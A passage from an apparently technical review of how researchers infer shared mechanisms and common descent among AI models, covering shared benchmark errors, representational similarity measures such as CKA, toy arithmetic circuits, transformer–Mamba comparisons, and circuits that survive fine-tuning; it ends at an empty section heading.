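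Better models may appear to share more errors only because some test questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Suppose this is true of 20 questions in a test of 1,000. Two excellent models will both answer all 20 correctly and be marked wrong, which adds 20 identical errors. If they both fail only 10 other questions, at least two-thirds of their joint errors will match. Two weak models both fail hundreds of other questions, so the 20 faulty ones hardly affect how often their errors match.

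Some errors that models share come from faulty questions or grading. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that people had translated into several languages. When most strong models failed a problem, the researchers had it translated again and retested the models, and they found that a significant portion of the errors came from bad translations. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) inspected six problems on which four models had all given the same answer and been marked wrong. On two of them, the models were right and the automatic grader had failed to recognise the format. The paper counts the other four as real errors from shared conventions, but this may be too strict, because on one of them the models gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave the same quantity per gram.

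A sound question can also lead models to the same wrong answer if that answer is attractive. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested language models on 3,202 questions that students had already answered, each with three wrong options. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive.

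This changes how much agreement to expect by chance. The 33% baseline for Helm assumes that models are equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. If about 75% of the models that got each question wrong chose the same option and the rest split evenly between the other two, unrelated models would agree about 60% of the time, which is the average that Kim and colleagues found. In the formula, a tempting wrong answer has a high p, so sharing it is weak evidence of common ancestry, whereas sharing an answer that few other models would give is strong evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, and that accurate models may choose them more often.

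Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to correct for this with 18 models from six families. For each pair, they used the answers of the other 16 models to estimate how tempting each wrong option is. If π_k is the estimated share of failing models that choose option k, two unrelated models that both fail should choose the same option with probability c = Σ π_k². They then measured agreement in excess of c, giving more weight to questions with a low c, where a match is more surprising. They still found excess agreement within and across families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

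The correction is probably too weak on questions that few models fail. It adds one imaginary vote to every wrong option to avoid probabilities of zero. Suppose a question has nine wrong options and five other models failed it, all choosing the same one. The estimated share of that option is then 6/14, and c is only 0.22, so a sixth and seventh model that also chose it would seem surprisingly alike. The correction can also be too strong. If most of the 16 models inherited a mistake from one source, the mistake will look like a tempting option, and the correction will remove real evidence of descent.

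Shared data could also explain the trend. *Three Ceilings* (2026) divides error into a common part and an idiosyncratic part, and assumes that progress removes the idiosyncratic part faster. This is plausible, because more training can correct a model's own errors but not a falsehood repeated across the web. The shared-data explanation is hard to separate from the one based on misleading questions. When a question misleads both students and models, it may be badly worded, or the models may have learned the students' misconceptions from human-written text.

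Models from different companies may still share ancestry, because developers train on text written by competitors' models. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Kuai and colleagues note that developers often use model-written text at this stage, so the finding is consistent with inheritance through distillation. It is also consistent with common selection pressure, since most companies train their assistants towards similar ideas of a good answer. A shared transformer design seems less important, because Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that models with other architectures, such as Mamba, may not add much diversity. They also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out wrong answer keys, since those can occur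 on easy questions too.

Ali (2026), *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found much weaker signs of ancestry. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal excess of structure remained, which Ali linked partly to two pairs of nearly identical models.

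On present evidence, we can infer little about descent from the average rate of shared errors, because tempting wrong options, faulty answer keys and common data would all produce such errors. Near-total agreement between two particular models is much better evidence. Rechecking the answer keys on questions that the best models all fail would be an easy way to find out how much of the accuracy trend is real.

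### Correlated forecasts

Forecasting questions list no wrong options, and their answers come from events rather than an answer key. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the models act almost as a single forecaster.

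The correlations overstate the similarity because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the questions resolve as yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's choices add 0.04, so their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. Real forecasters have some skill, which lowers this figure. A better test would compare forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no, which holds the outcome constant. The human range comes from earlier research on other judgements, so it may not be directly comparable.

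Spiro names training data, fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not try to separate them. One result suggests that the models may have learned their biases from human writing in the training data. Before ChatGPT's release, people on Metaculus overestimated the probability of events in much the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in questions resolved after the release.

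### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

The assumption that separate ancestors are independent is the least realistic for AI, because two models with different initialisations may have trained on the same web crawl. Suppose one crawl in ten contains a misleading page, and half of the models trained on such a crawl acquire a quirk from it. A model then has the quirk with probability 0.05, as in the earlier example. The probability that two models both have it is 0.0025 if they trained on unrelated crawls, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 if they trained separately on the same crawl, and about 0.033 if they share an ancestor and e^(−rt) = 0.8. The shared quirk therefore favours inherited weights over unrelated training by about 13 to 1, but over separate training on the same crawl by only 1.3 to 1.

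Other assumptions fail in particular cases:

- Two developers may fine-tune the same base model and then train on text from the same teacher. Their models can then match because of the teacher, even when the base model lacked the trait.
- A developer who knows about a fault in the base model may train it away, which can make the fault rarer in that model than in unrelated ones.
- Companies that cannot afford to pretrain a strong model may reach high accuracy only by building on someone else's. The probability of a trait that comes with accuracy then depends on ancestry.
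- If the recipe builds a trait in, as it does with attention heads, p is 1 and the match carries no information about weights.

The quantities in the formula are also less stable than in the biological model. The rate r depends more on the amount and kind of further training than on elapsed time, and one round of fine-tuning may remove a mechanism that ten others left intact. The value of p changes as training recipes change. Models with several ancestors fit neither hypothesis well.

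### When documents settle the question

Much of the time, researchers don't need to infer ancestry from similarity. Developers often state which model they started from, and for open models anyone can compare the weights or use the lineage reconstruction tools described earlier. Projects such as Pythia and OLMo publish their data and training code, so researchers can also establish that two models started separately. These records can be wrong, as they were for some Pythia variants. The lack of a disclosed link between two models is also not evidence that their ancestry is separate, as the Google and Writer models show.

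Knowing that two models share an ancestor does not show that they inherited a given mechanism from it, since both may have acquired it during similar fine-tuning. AI researchers can often examine the common ancestor directly because the base model still exists as a file, which biologists can almost never do. If the base model already has the mechanism, inheritance is the natural explanation for finding it in both descendants. If the base model lacks it, the descendants acquired it later, and researchers can look for the cause in their fine-tuning data.

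## What separately trained models have in common

When no base model is available, a researcher can train new models from fresh random weights and see whether the mechanism appears. These models cannot have inherited learned weights, so anything they share came from their training conditions or from chance. Repeating the training also gives an estimate of the base rate p. Some researchers have changed only the random seed, and others have also changed the architecture, the data and the developer.

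### Models that differ only in their random seed

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, each from a different initialisation. The networks' accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. To compare them internally, the researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded to a large set of test photographs, then paired each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose responses correlated most strongly with its own.

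In the first layer, the correlations of these pairs ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so many units had an almost exact counterpart, but some had none. Li and colleagues suggest that some units go unmatched because the networks divide the same work differently. For example, one network might use six units to represent faces and another five. They also found that small groups of units often captured the same information in both networks even when individual units did not match. In Yamins and Nayebi's terms, this is closer to weak than to strong alignment.

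Exact counterparts also exist in language models, but they are a small minority. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons (the units of the feed-forward blocks) consistently responded to the same inputs across the models. The researchers reasoned that a new seed is the smallest change one can make, so models that differ more should share no more neurons than this. By that reasoning, a new lineage would share very few individual neurons with today's models, although it could have the same features spread over different neurons.

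The few neurons that recur across models seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study, tracked them through the training of five models and found that switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse. The neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in the deeper layers, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later stages.

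Five training runs are too few to estimate a base rate precisely, though. If p were only 0.55, a mechanism would still appear in all five runs about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A mechanism found in all five models might therefore be missing from nearly half of models trained the same way. Even a precise estimate would apply only to the architecture and text used in those runs.

Models with different seeds are more alike at a coarser level of description. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by how the attention heads of a small language model respond to them, placing tokens close together if the responses are similar. The maps for four seeds had the same overall shape, including a "fin" of spacing tokens such as blanks and line breaks. They differed in detail, and the researchers could not explain the differences because they had studied only one of the models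 closely.

Agreement also depends on the stage of training. According to *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, models that differ only in their seed begin with nearly uniform predictions, then converge sharply, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that larger models can get closer to a single best solution. But the study compared predictions, so it shows convergence in behaviour without establishing whether the models share mechanisms.

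### Small networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can try to work out the entire algorithm that a very small network learns when trained on arithmetic. The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, both below a fixed number such as 59, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by that number. With 59, if a is 40 and b is 30, the sum is 70 and the answer is 11.

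Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for a larger modulus. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The algorithm has four steps:

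1. The embedding stores the position of a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the position of b in the same way.
2. The network multiplies these values to find the position of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

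The network does not need a separate step for finding the remainder, because 70 and 11 are at the same place on the circle. It adds scores from several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the right answer, 11, scores 1 and the wrong answer 12 scores 0.994. With k = 20, the answer 12 scores −0.53, so adding the two scores puts 11 well ahead. Other wrong answers still score close to the right one, and adding more frequencies separates them.

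Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found networks that use a different one. These networks average the positions of a and b instead of multiplying them. The midpoint between the two positions lies on the line through the centre of the circle at the angle w(a+b)/2, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, as if the circle were a sliced pizza. Its score for c is

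|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is near the centre and every answer scores close to zero at that frequency, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. A Clock network's scores don't shrink in this way, so checking whether a network's confidence depends on a − b can distinguish the two algorithms.

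Small changes in the settings or the initialisation determined which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several at once. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, probably because attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, which makes the products in step 2 easy to compute. Networks with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the Pizza. At this level of description, then, networks can learn different mechanisms even for a simple, exact task.

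### The dispute over group composition

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. For this group, the network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve such tasks with a general form of the Clock. A matrix ρ(g) can represent each shuffle g, so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network stores the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the circle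 and the algorithm is the Clock.

Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm consistently, across several groups and more than one architecture. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks varied arbitrarily in which ones they used and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues called this mixed evidence for universality, and it supports the weak form of the hypothesis.

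*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different algorithm in small networks on the same task, one that uses sets of shuffles called cosets. One coset contains all the shuffles that move the third card to the top. The combined shuffle belongs to it if the first shuffle moves the third card to some position and the second moves the card at that position to the top. A network can check this without multiplying matrices, using units that respond to the cosets its inputs belong to, and enough of these checks identify the answer.

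The disagreement is hard to settle because the same weights can fit both descriptions. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that shows where each card goes. This table is one of the matrix representations, and it is made up of a trivial one and a 4 × 4 one. An analysis in terms of matrices will therefore find the 4 × 4 representation even in the weights of a network that only tracks where cards go. Researchers have to examine the network's intermediate steps to tell whether it actually multiplies matrices.

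In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the accounts. They reasoned that a correct and complete explanation of a network should yield a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy, and that the proof should take less computation than trying every input. Their own, more detailed explanation yielded proofs of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles. The explanations from the two earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, so each was at best incomplete. The unified account also has a gap, because it did not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of networks.

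In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm for modular addition. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 5, numbers close together on the circle are roughly 12 apart, such as 0, 12, 24, 35 and 47. A unit tuned to that part of the circle responds to all of them, so it gives a rough remainder after division by about 12. Several rough remainders together identify the answer, much as exact remainders do in the Chinese remainder theorem.

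Any two algorithms can look the same if they are described vaguely enough, so it matters whether the shared description predicts anything. This one implies that the number of frequencies a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers' experimental results matched this prediction. According to the researchers, multilayer networks and transformers both use approximate remainders. Whether a network multiplies or averages positions depends on its design and settings, and the frequencies it uses vary from run to run.

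### Measuring similarity in larger models

Large language models are too complicated to read in this way, so researchers usually compare their internal representations of the same inputs. CKA, the measure that Li, Vu and colleagues used to compare models with overlapping data, works as follows. Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each unit in a layer of model A, with every column shifted so that its average is zero. Let Y be the same table for model B. Then

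CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if one table is a rotated and uniformly rescaled version of the other. CKA takes account of all the distances between inputs, large and small.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses much less information. For each input, one finds the k closest other inputs in model A and the k closest in model B, then calculates what share of them appears in both lists. Changing the distances has no effect as long as their order stays the same.

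Both measures give unrelated models a positive score, but this chance level differs greatly between them. For nearest neighbours it is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs, or about 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. For CKA, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives it as √(r_A · r_B)/(n − 1), where r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two models spread their representations. If both models use about 200 dimensions, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is about 0.2. Larger models often use more dimensions, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if they have nothing in common.

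Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

### The reanalysis of the Platonic hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems. They shuffled one model's inputs, so that its response to one caption was compared with the other model's response to an unrelated image, and recalculated the score. They repeated this many times to find what scores chance produces. If s is the real score and τ is the level that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. When the reported score was the highest over all layers, they also took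 the highest over all layers after each shuffle.

Following the method of Huh and colleagues, they applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after the philosopher's interest in relations between things. They say the CKA trend disappeared, but a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some of it may remain.

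Distances did not match across models even within neighbourhoods. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. So two models may both place "violin" next to "cello" and "viola" but differ in how much closer these three words are to each other than to "trumpet".

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the highest one largely sets the threshold τ, even if it comes from a layer other than the one where the models are most alike. For the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not change the direction of the trend. They conclude that the evidence does not settle whether global convergence occurs.

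They also show how two models can learn the same relationships and still get a low CKA score. In a simple mathematical setting, two standard objectives for contrastive learning lead to squared distances D and 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. If t = 0.5, the squared distances 0.5, 1 and 2 in one model become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. The order is the same, so all the neighbours match, but the large distances are compressed and CKA falls. The training objective can therefore affect the distances between points without changing which points are neighbours.

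Networks trained on the same objective can still have representations with different geometry. For example, if a network compresses its input with one linear layer and reconstructs it with another, the first layer can stretch its output and the second can undo the stretch without changing the reconstruction or the loss. When this model is trained by gradient descent in very small steps, the stretch depends partly on the initialisation, so distances between representations differ between runs, however much data is used. Weight decay removes this difference. Experiments on this model confirmed the theory's main predictions, but some results on ordinary trained networks contradicted them, so the theory offers only a possible explanation for differences between seeds.

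Nearest-neighbour agreement depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues (2026) tested the Platonic hypothesis on much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The overlap between vision and language models fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 samples to about 0.001 with 15 million, according to *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a blog essay on this debate. A larger collection is a stricter test because it offers more close matches. For a picture of a guitar, a collection of 1,024 may contain only one other guitar, and both models will choose it, but a collection of 15 million contains thousands, and the models can choose different ones.

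The drop is partly due to this change of scale. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. The score of 0.001 is also far above the score expected by chance, which is about 0.00000007 for one neighbour among 15 million inputs. The representations in vision and language models therefore match on broad groups of similar things, and much less on which item is closest. These scores compare the models' representations, not their mechanisms.

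### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling the inputs shows how similar unrelated representations would look, but not how similar two models were before training. That similarity can be high, and the untrained language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* even had a higher CKA than the trained ones.

The untrained networks also agreed on 59% of nearest neighbours, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. They were alike because they processed the same inputs with similar architectures. For example, two inputs that share many words can produce similar activity in an untrained network. The paper concludes that training makes models less similar, as each develops its own specialised circuits.

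Other results point the opposite way. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) ran a similar test on Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's FLAN-T5, using a few dozen words and concepts as inputs.

| Models and inputs | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models, reasoning problems | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
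| 14 language models, reasoning problems | Nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, words | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, words | Nearest neighbours | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Both studies found untrained networks more alike than trained ones by CKA, but only the larger study found this by nearest neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of trained models to a few units whose activity is so large that they dominate the score. Such units would affect nearest neighbours less, so they do not explain why the larger study found untrained networks more alike on both measures. The studies also used different models and inputs. FLAN-T5 reads text in both directions, whereas the 14 models read only from left to right, and long problems may have more surface similarities than single words.

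For this reason, a high similarity score between two trained models is not enough to show that training on the same task made them alike. The score should exceed that of untrained networks with the same designs and inputs, on a measure that a few very active units cannot dominate. Few results in this field meet that standard.

### Transformers and state-space models

Changing the architecture tests whether a mechanism depends on particular architectural components. State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads and instead rely on a running summary of the preceding text. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared state-space models with transformers of the same size, mainly Mamba with Pythia. Mamba and Pythia use the same tokeniser and were trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile, so the comparison changes the architecture while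 keeping the data largely fixed.

In the transformers, a single direction accounted for much of the variation between token representations, while in the state-space models the variation was spread over many directions. Attention seems to cause this difference. In Jamba2, which alternates between attention and Mamba layers, the variation became more concentrated after each attention layer and more evenly spread again over the following Mamba layers.

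The models were otherwise very similar. When the researchers passed each model's representations through a narrow bottleneck, its predictions worsened by about the same amount for both architectures at almost every layer. Simple classifiers also needed about the same number of dimensions to read off facts such as a person's occupation. Individual tokens had largely the same nearest neighbours in both models. CKA was low for ordinary text but high when the inputs all concerned one kind of fact, such as occupations or capitals.

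This local agreement appeared early in training. After about 4% of its training, Pythia's neighbourhoods already resembled those of the finished Mamba, whereas its overall geometry took about 25% to settle. One explanation is that the statistics of the text determine which tokens belong together, and any competent language model learns these quickly. These findings concern information the models contain, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use it when generating text.

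In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing mechanisms. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, each active only occasionally, and found that most features in Mamba had a close counterpart in a transformer. They also traced how Mamba completes a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do in transformers. They found similar steps, except that information about a token enters Mamba's running summary one position later. The two architectures therefore share an induction mechanism at the level of steps but not of components, because Mamba has no heads.

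### Representing a problem and answering it

Models from different developers may represent a question in similar ways and then work out the answer differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. For each model, the researchers treated the first layer at which a classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly as the point of decision. The average CKA between models, a measure of how similar their representations are, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

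The paper interprets this as shared perception followed by divergent reasoning. But the last layers also prepare the next token, and models with different tokenisers choose from different vocabularies. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if the models reasoned the same way.

The models' representations were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Attention was spread more evenly across the text on hard problems, which the researchers suggest makes the models' activity less distinctive. Mathematics was an exception, with a similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. The researchers suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must do it similarly. This explanation matches the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result and say it needs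 a separate test.

A further experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict one model's success from its internal activity also predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the relevant part of the activity, between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed, depending on which problems they included. The shared information therefore had little effect on the answers.

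### Moving activity from one model to another

A more direct test of whether models can use each other's representations is to transplant them. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's middle-layer activity into the form another model uses. For three pairs of models that read from left to right, the translated activity was closest to the correct one of 20 test questions 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With FLAN-T5 as the receiving model, the translation did no better than guessing.

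Next, he inserted the translated activity into the receiving model as it wrote, and checked whether its text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. This worked for one pair, from Qwen2 to Microsoft's Phi-3, in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he inserted activity from an unrelated question. It failed for both pairs in which Mistral-7B received the activity, although the translation had looked just as good before insertion. Even in the successful trials, the text was only loosely related to the original question. For example, after receiving activity from a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

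The evidence is weak because the one positive result barely reached statistical significance and the work is a preprint by a single researcher who relied heavily on AI agents. The failures could also be due to details such as the choice of layer or the compression of the model's weights. Even a success would not show that the models share a mechanism, because the translating network was trained to bridge differences between them. At most, the evidence supports a rough coding of the topic that Qwen2 and Phi-3 share and that Phi-3 can act on.

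## The argument from common descent to future systems

Once researchers know that today's models inherited a mechanism, they can use that fact to predict what a system nobody has built yet will be like. This argument from common descent has four premises:

1. Today's models share the mechanism because they inherited it.
2. A channel of inheritance links the future system to them.
3. That channel carries this particular mechanism.
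4. Later training does not remove it.

If every premise is true, the future system will have the mechanism, but usually none of the premises is certain. If each had a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be about 0.66. The future system might also develop the mechanism independently, so the prediction could come true even if a premise were false.

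A system fine-tuned from an existing model starts with that model's mechanism, so the only doubt is whether the mechanism survives later training. A system trained from fresh random weights may have no link to today's models, or may have one that cannot pass the mechanism on.

If the future system's parent has the mechanism, it makes no difference why today's models have it. The premise that they inherited it matters when nobody outside a company can examine the parent, so researchers must infer its properties from its released descendants. Levy and Currie describe this inference from living relatives to their ancestor. It fails if the descendants acquired the mechanism during similar fine-tuning, because a new model built on the same parent would then have it only after that kind of fine-tuning.

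### Why ancestry supports detailed predictions

Alan Love, a philosopher of biology, argues that extrapolating from one organism to another is legitimate to the degree that the function in question is homologous (inherited from a common ancestor) rather than analogous (similar but not inherited from one). He holds that organisms can inherit activities as well as structures, and that classifying an activity by its ancestry supports generalisations about its causes.

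Studying how a pigeon's wing bones move teaches us a lot about sparrows, because pigeons and sparrows inherited the same wing, but nothing about flies, whose wings also produce flight but have no bones. Griffiths, in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, describes how Johannes Müller worked out the development of the human urinary and genital organs in the 1830s by studying salamanders, frogs and birds, choosing whichever animal showed a given stage best. Müller could combine the results because he was confident that he was looking at the same organ each time. Ereshefsky (2012), in *Homology thinking*, adds that explanations citing a trait's history are more detailed than the corresponding explanations by analogy.

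In AI, "copies from context" is a category like "flies", since models can copy in different ways, just as animals can fly in different ways. If we know which attention heads do the copying in one model, we have reason to expect the same heads to do it in a model fine-tuned from it, but no reason to expect this in an unrelated model that copies equally well.

But a function can be inherited while the mechanism behind it changes. In most mammals, the SRY gene on the Y chromosome triggers male development. Griffiths notes that some species of the rodent genus Ellobius have lost both the gene and the chromosome, yet their male characteristics and the chain of gene activity that produces them are homologous to those of other mammals. So the phrase "to the degree that homology characterises the function" needs to specify what is homologous. Two related models might share the overall steps of a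 procedure but carry them out with different heads, in which case a prediction about the steps would succeed and a prediction about the heads would fail.

### How much ancestry adds

The model of trait change behind Sober and Steel's likelihood ratio also gives a prediction. If an ancestor has the mechanism, a descendant either keeps it undisturbed, with probability e^(−rt), or has it with the base rate p. The descendant's overall probability is therefore

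p + (1 − p) · e^(−rt)

A new lineage has no such ancestor, so its probability is just p. With e^(−rt) = 0.8, the results are as follows:

| Mechanism | Base rate p | Descendant | New lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Develops in half of models | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Develops in most models | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Ancestry adds (1 − p) · e^(−rt) to the probability that a descendant has a mechanism. This is 0.76 for the quirk and 0.08 for the mechanism that most models develop anyway, so ancestry is most informative about mechanisms that few networks would develop by themselves. It is less informative when researchers have examined a sister model instead of the ancestor, because the mechanism must then have survived in two lines. In that case e^(−2rt) replaces e^(−rt), and the quirk's probability in the descendant falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

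The value 0.8 is only an illustration, and the model simplifies training. It treats a mechanism as present or absent, although a circuit can survive in part. It also assumes that events occur at random and at a steady rate, but developers look for faults and train against them, so a known fault may be much less likely to survive than an unnoticed quirk. Finally, it assumes that an AI system that has lost a mechanism regains it with the same probability p that a system trained from scratch develops it, but a short round of fine-tuning may be unable to rebuild something that took a long pretraining run to form.

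A trait can leave traces in a model even after it disappears. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that went through one stage of fine-tuning and then a second stage that reversed it. When their behaviour scores had returned to the starting level, the models still assigned higher probabilities to the first stage's training data than the original model did, and those with more first-stage training recovered the reversed behaviour faster. The formula can't represent this effect, because in it a lost trait leaves no trace.

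### Circuits after fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that a mechanism can survive fine-tuning comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies Meta's Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Each model reads a text that lists seven objects and the labelled box that holds each, and is then asked what one of the boxes contains.

The researchers first identified Llama-7B's circuit for this task, a set of 72 attention heads in four groups. The heads locate the correct object in the text, pass its position along, and then retrieve the object from that position. The researchers then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value and measured accuracy again. They repeated this test in the fine-tuned models, leaving the same 72 heads unchanged.

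| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Guessing would give 0.14, and random sets of heads of the same size scored close to zero. The inherited circuit accounted for 88% to 97% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, and the groups of heads kept their roles. When the researchers transplanted activity from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B, it got better at the task, and they traced most of the gain to better handling of positions. The two arithmetic models had also added to the mechanism, since a fresh search of each turned up a circuit of 175 heads that contained roughly the original 72.

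A smaller case supports the same conclusion. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-2 small on sentences that must be completed with a later year, such as the end date of a war. The resulting circuit was similar to the one earlier work had found in the original model, and the attention head the researchers examined closely did the same job as before.

In both studies the model could already do the task, so fine-tuning could improve an existing ability. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the pretrained models did badly. They compared circuits at successive points in fine-tuning and counted changes to the components and to the connections between them. Relative to the size of the original circuit, connections changed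 two to three times as much as components. The early layers changed least, and most new components appeared in the middle and later layers.

This result is consistent with the box experiment. A model that fails at a task can't pass on a working mechanism for it, so the study shows how fine-tuning builds one, mostly by reconnecting inherited parts. The result does limit what we can predict from the parent. We can expect to find most of its components in the descendant, but not necessarily in the same arrangement.

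### Circuits during longer training

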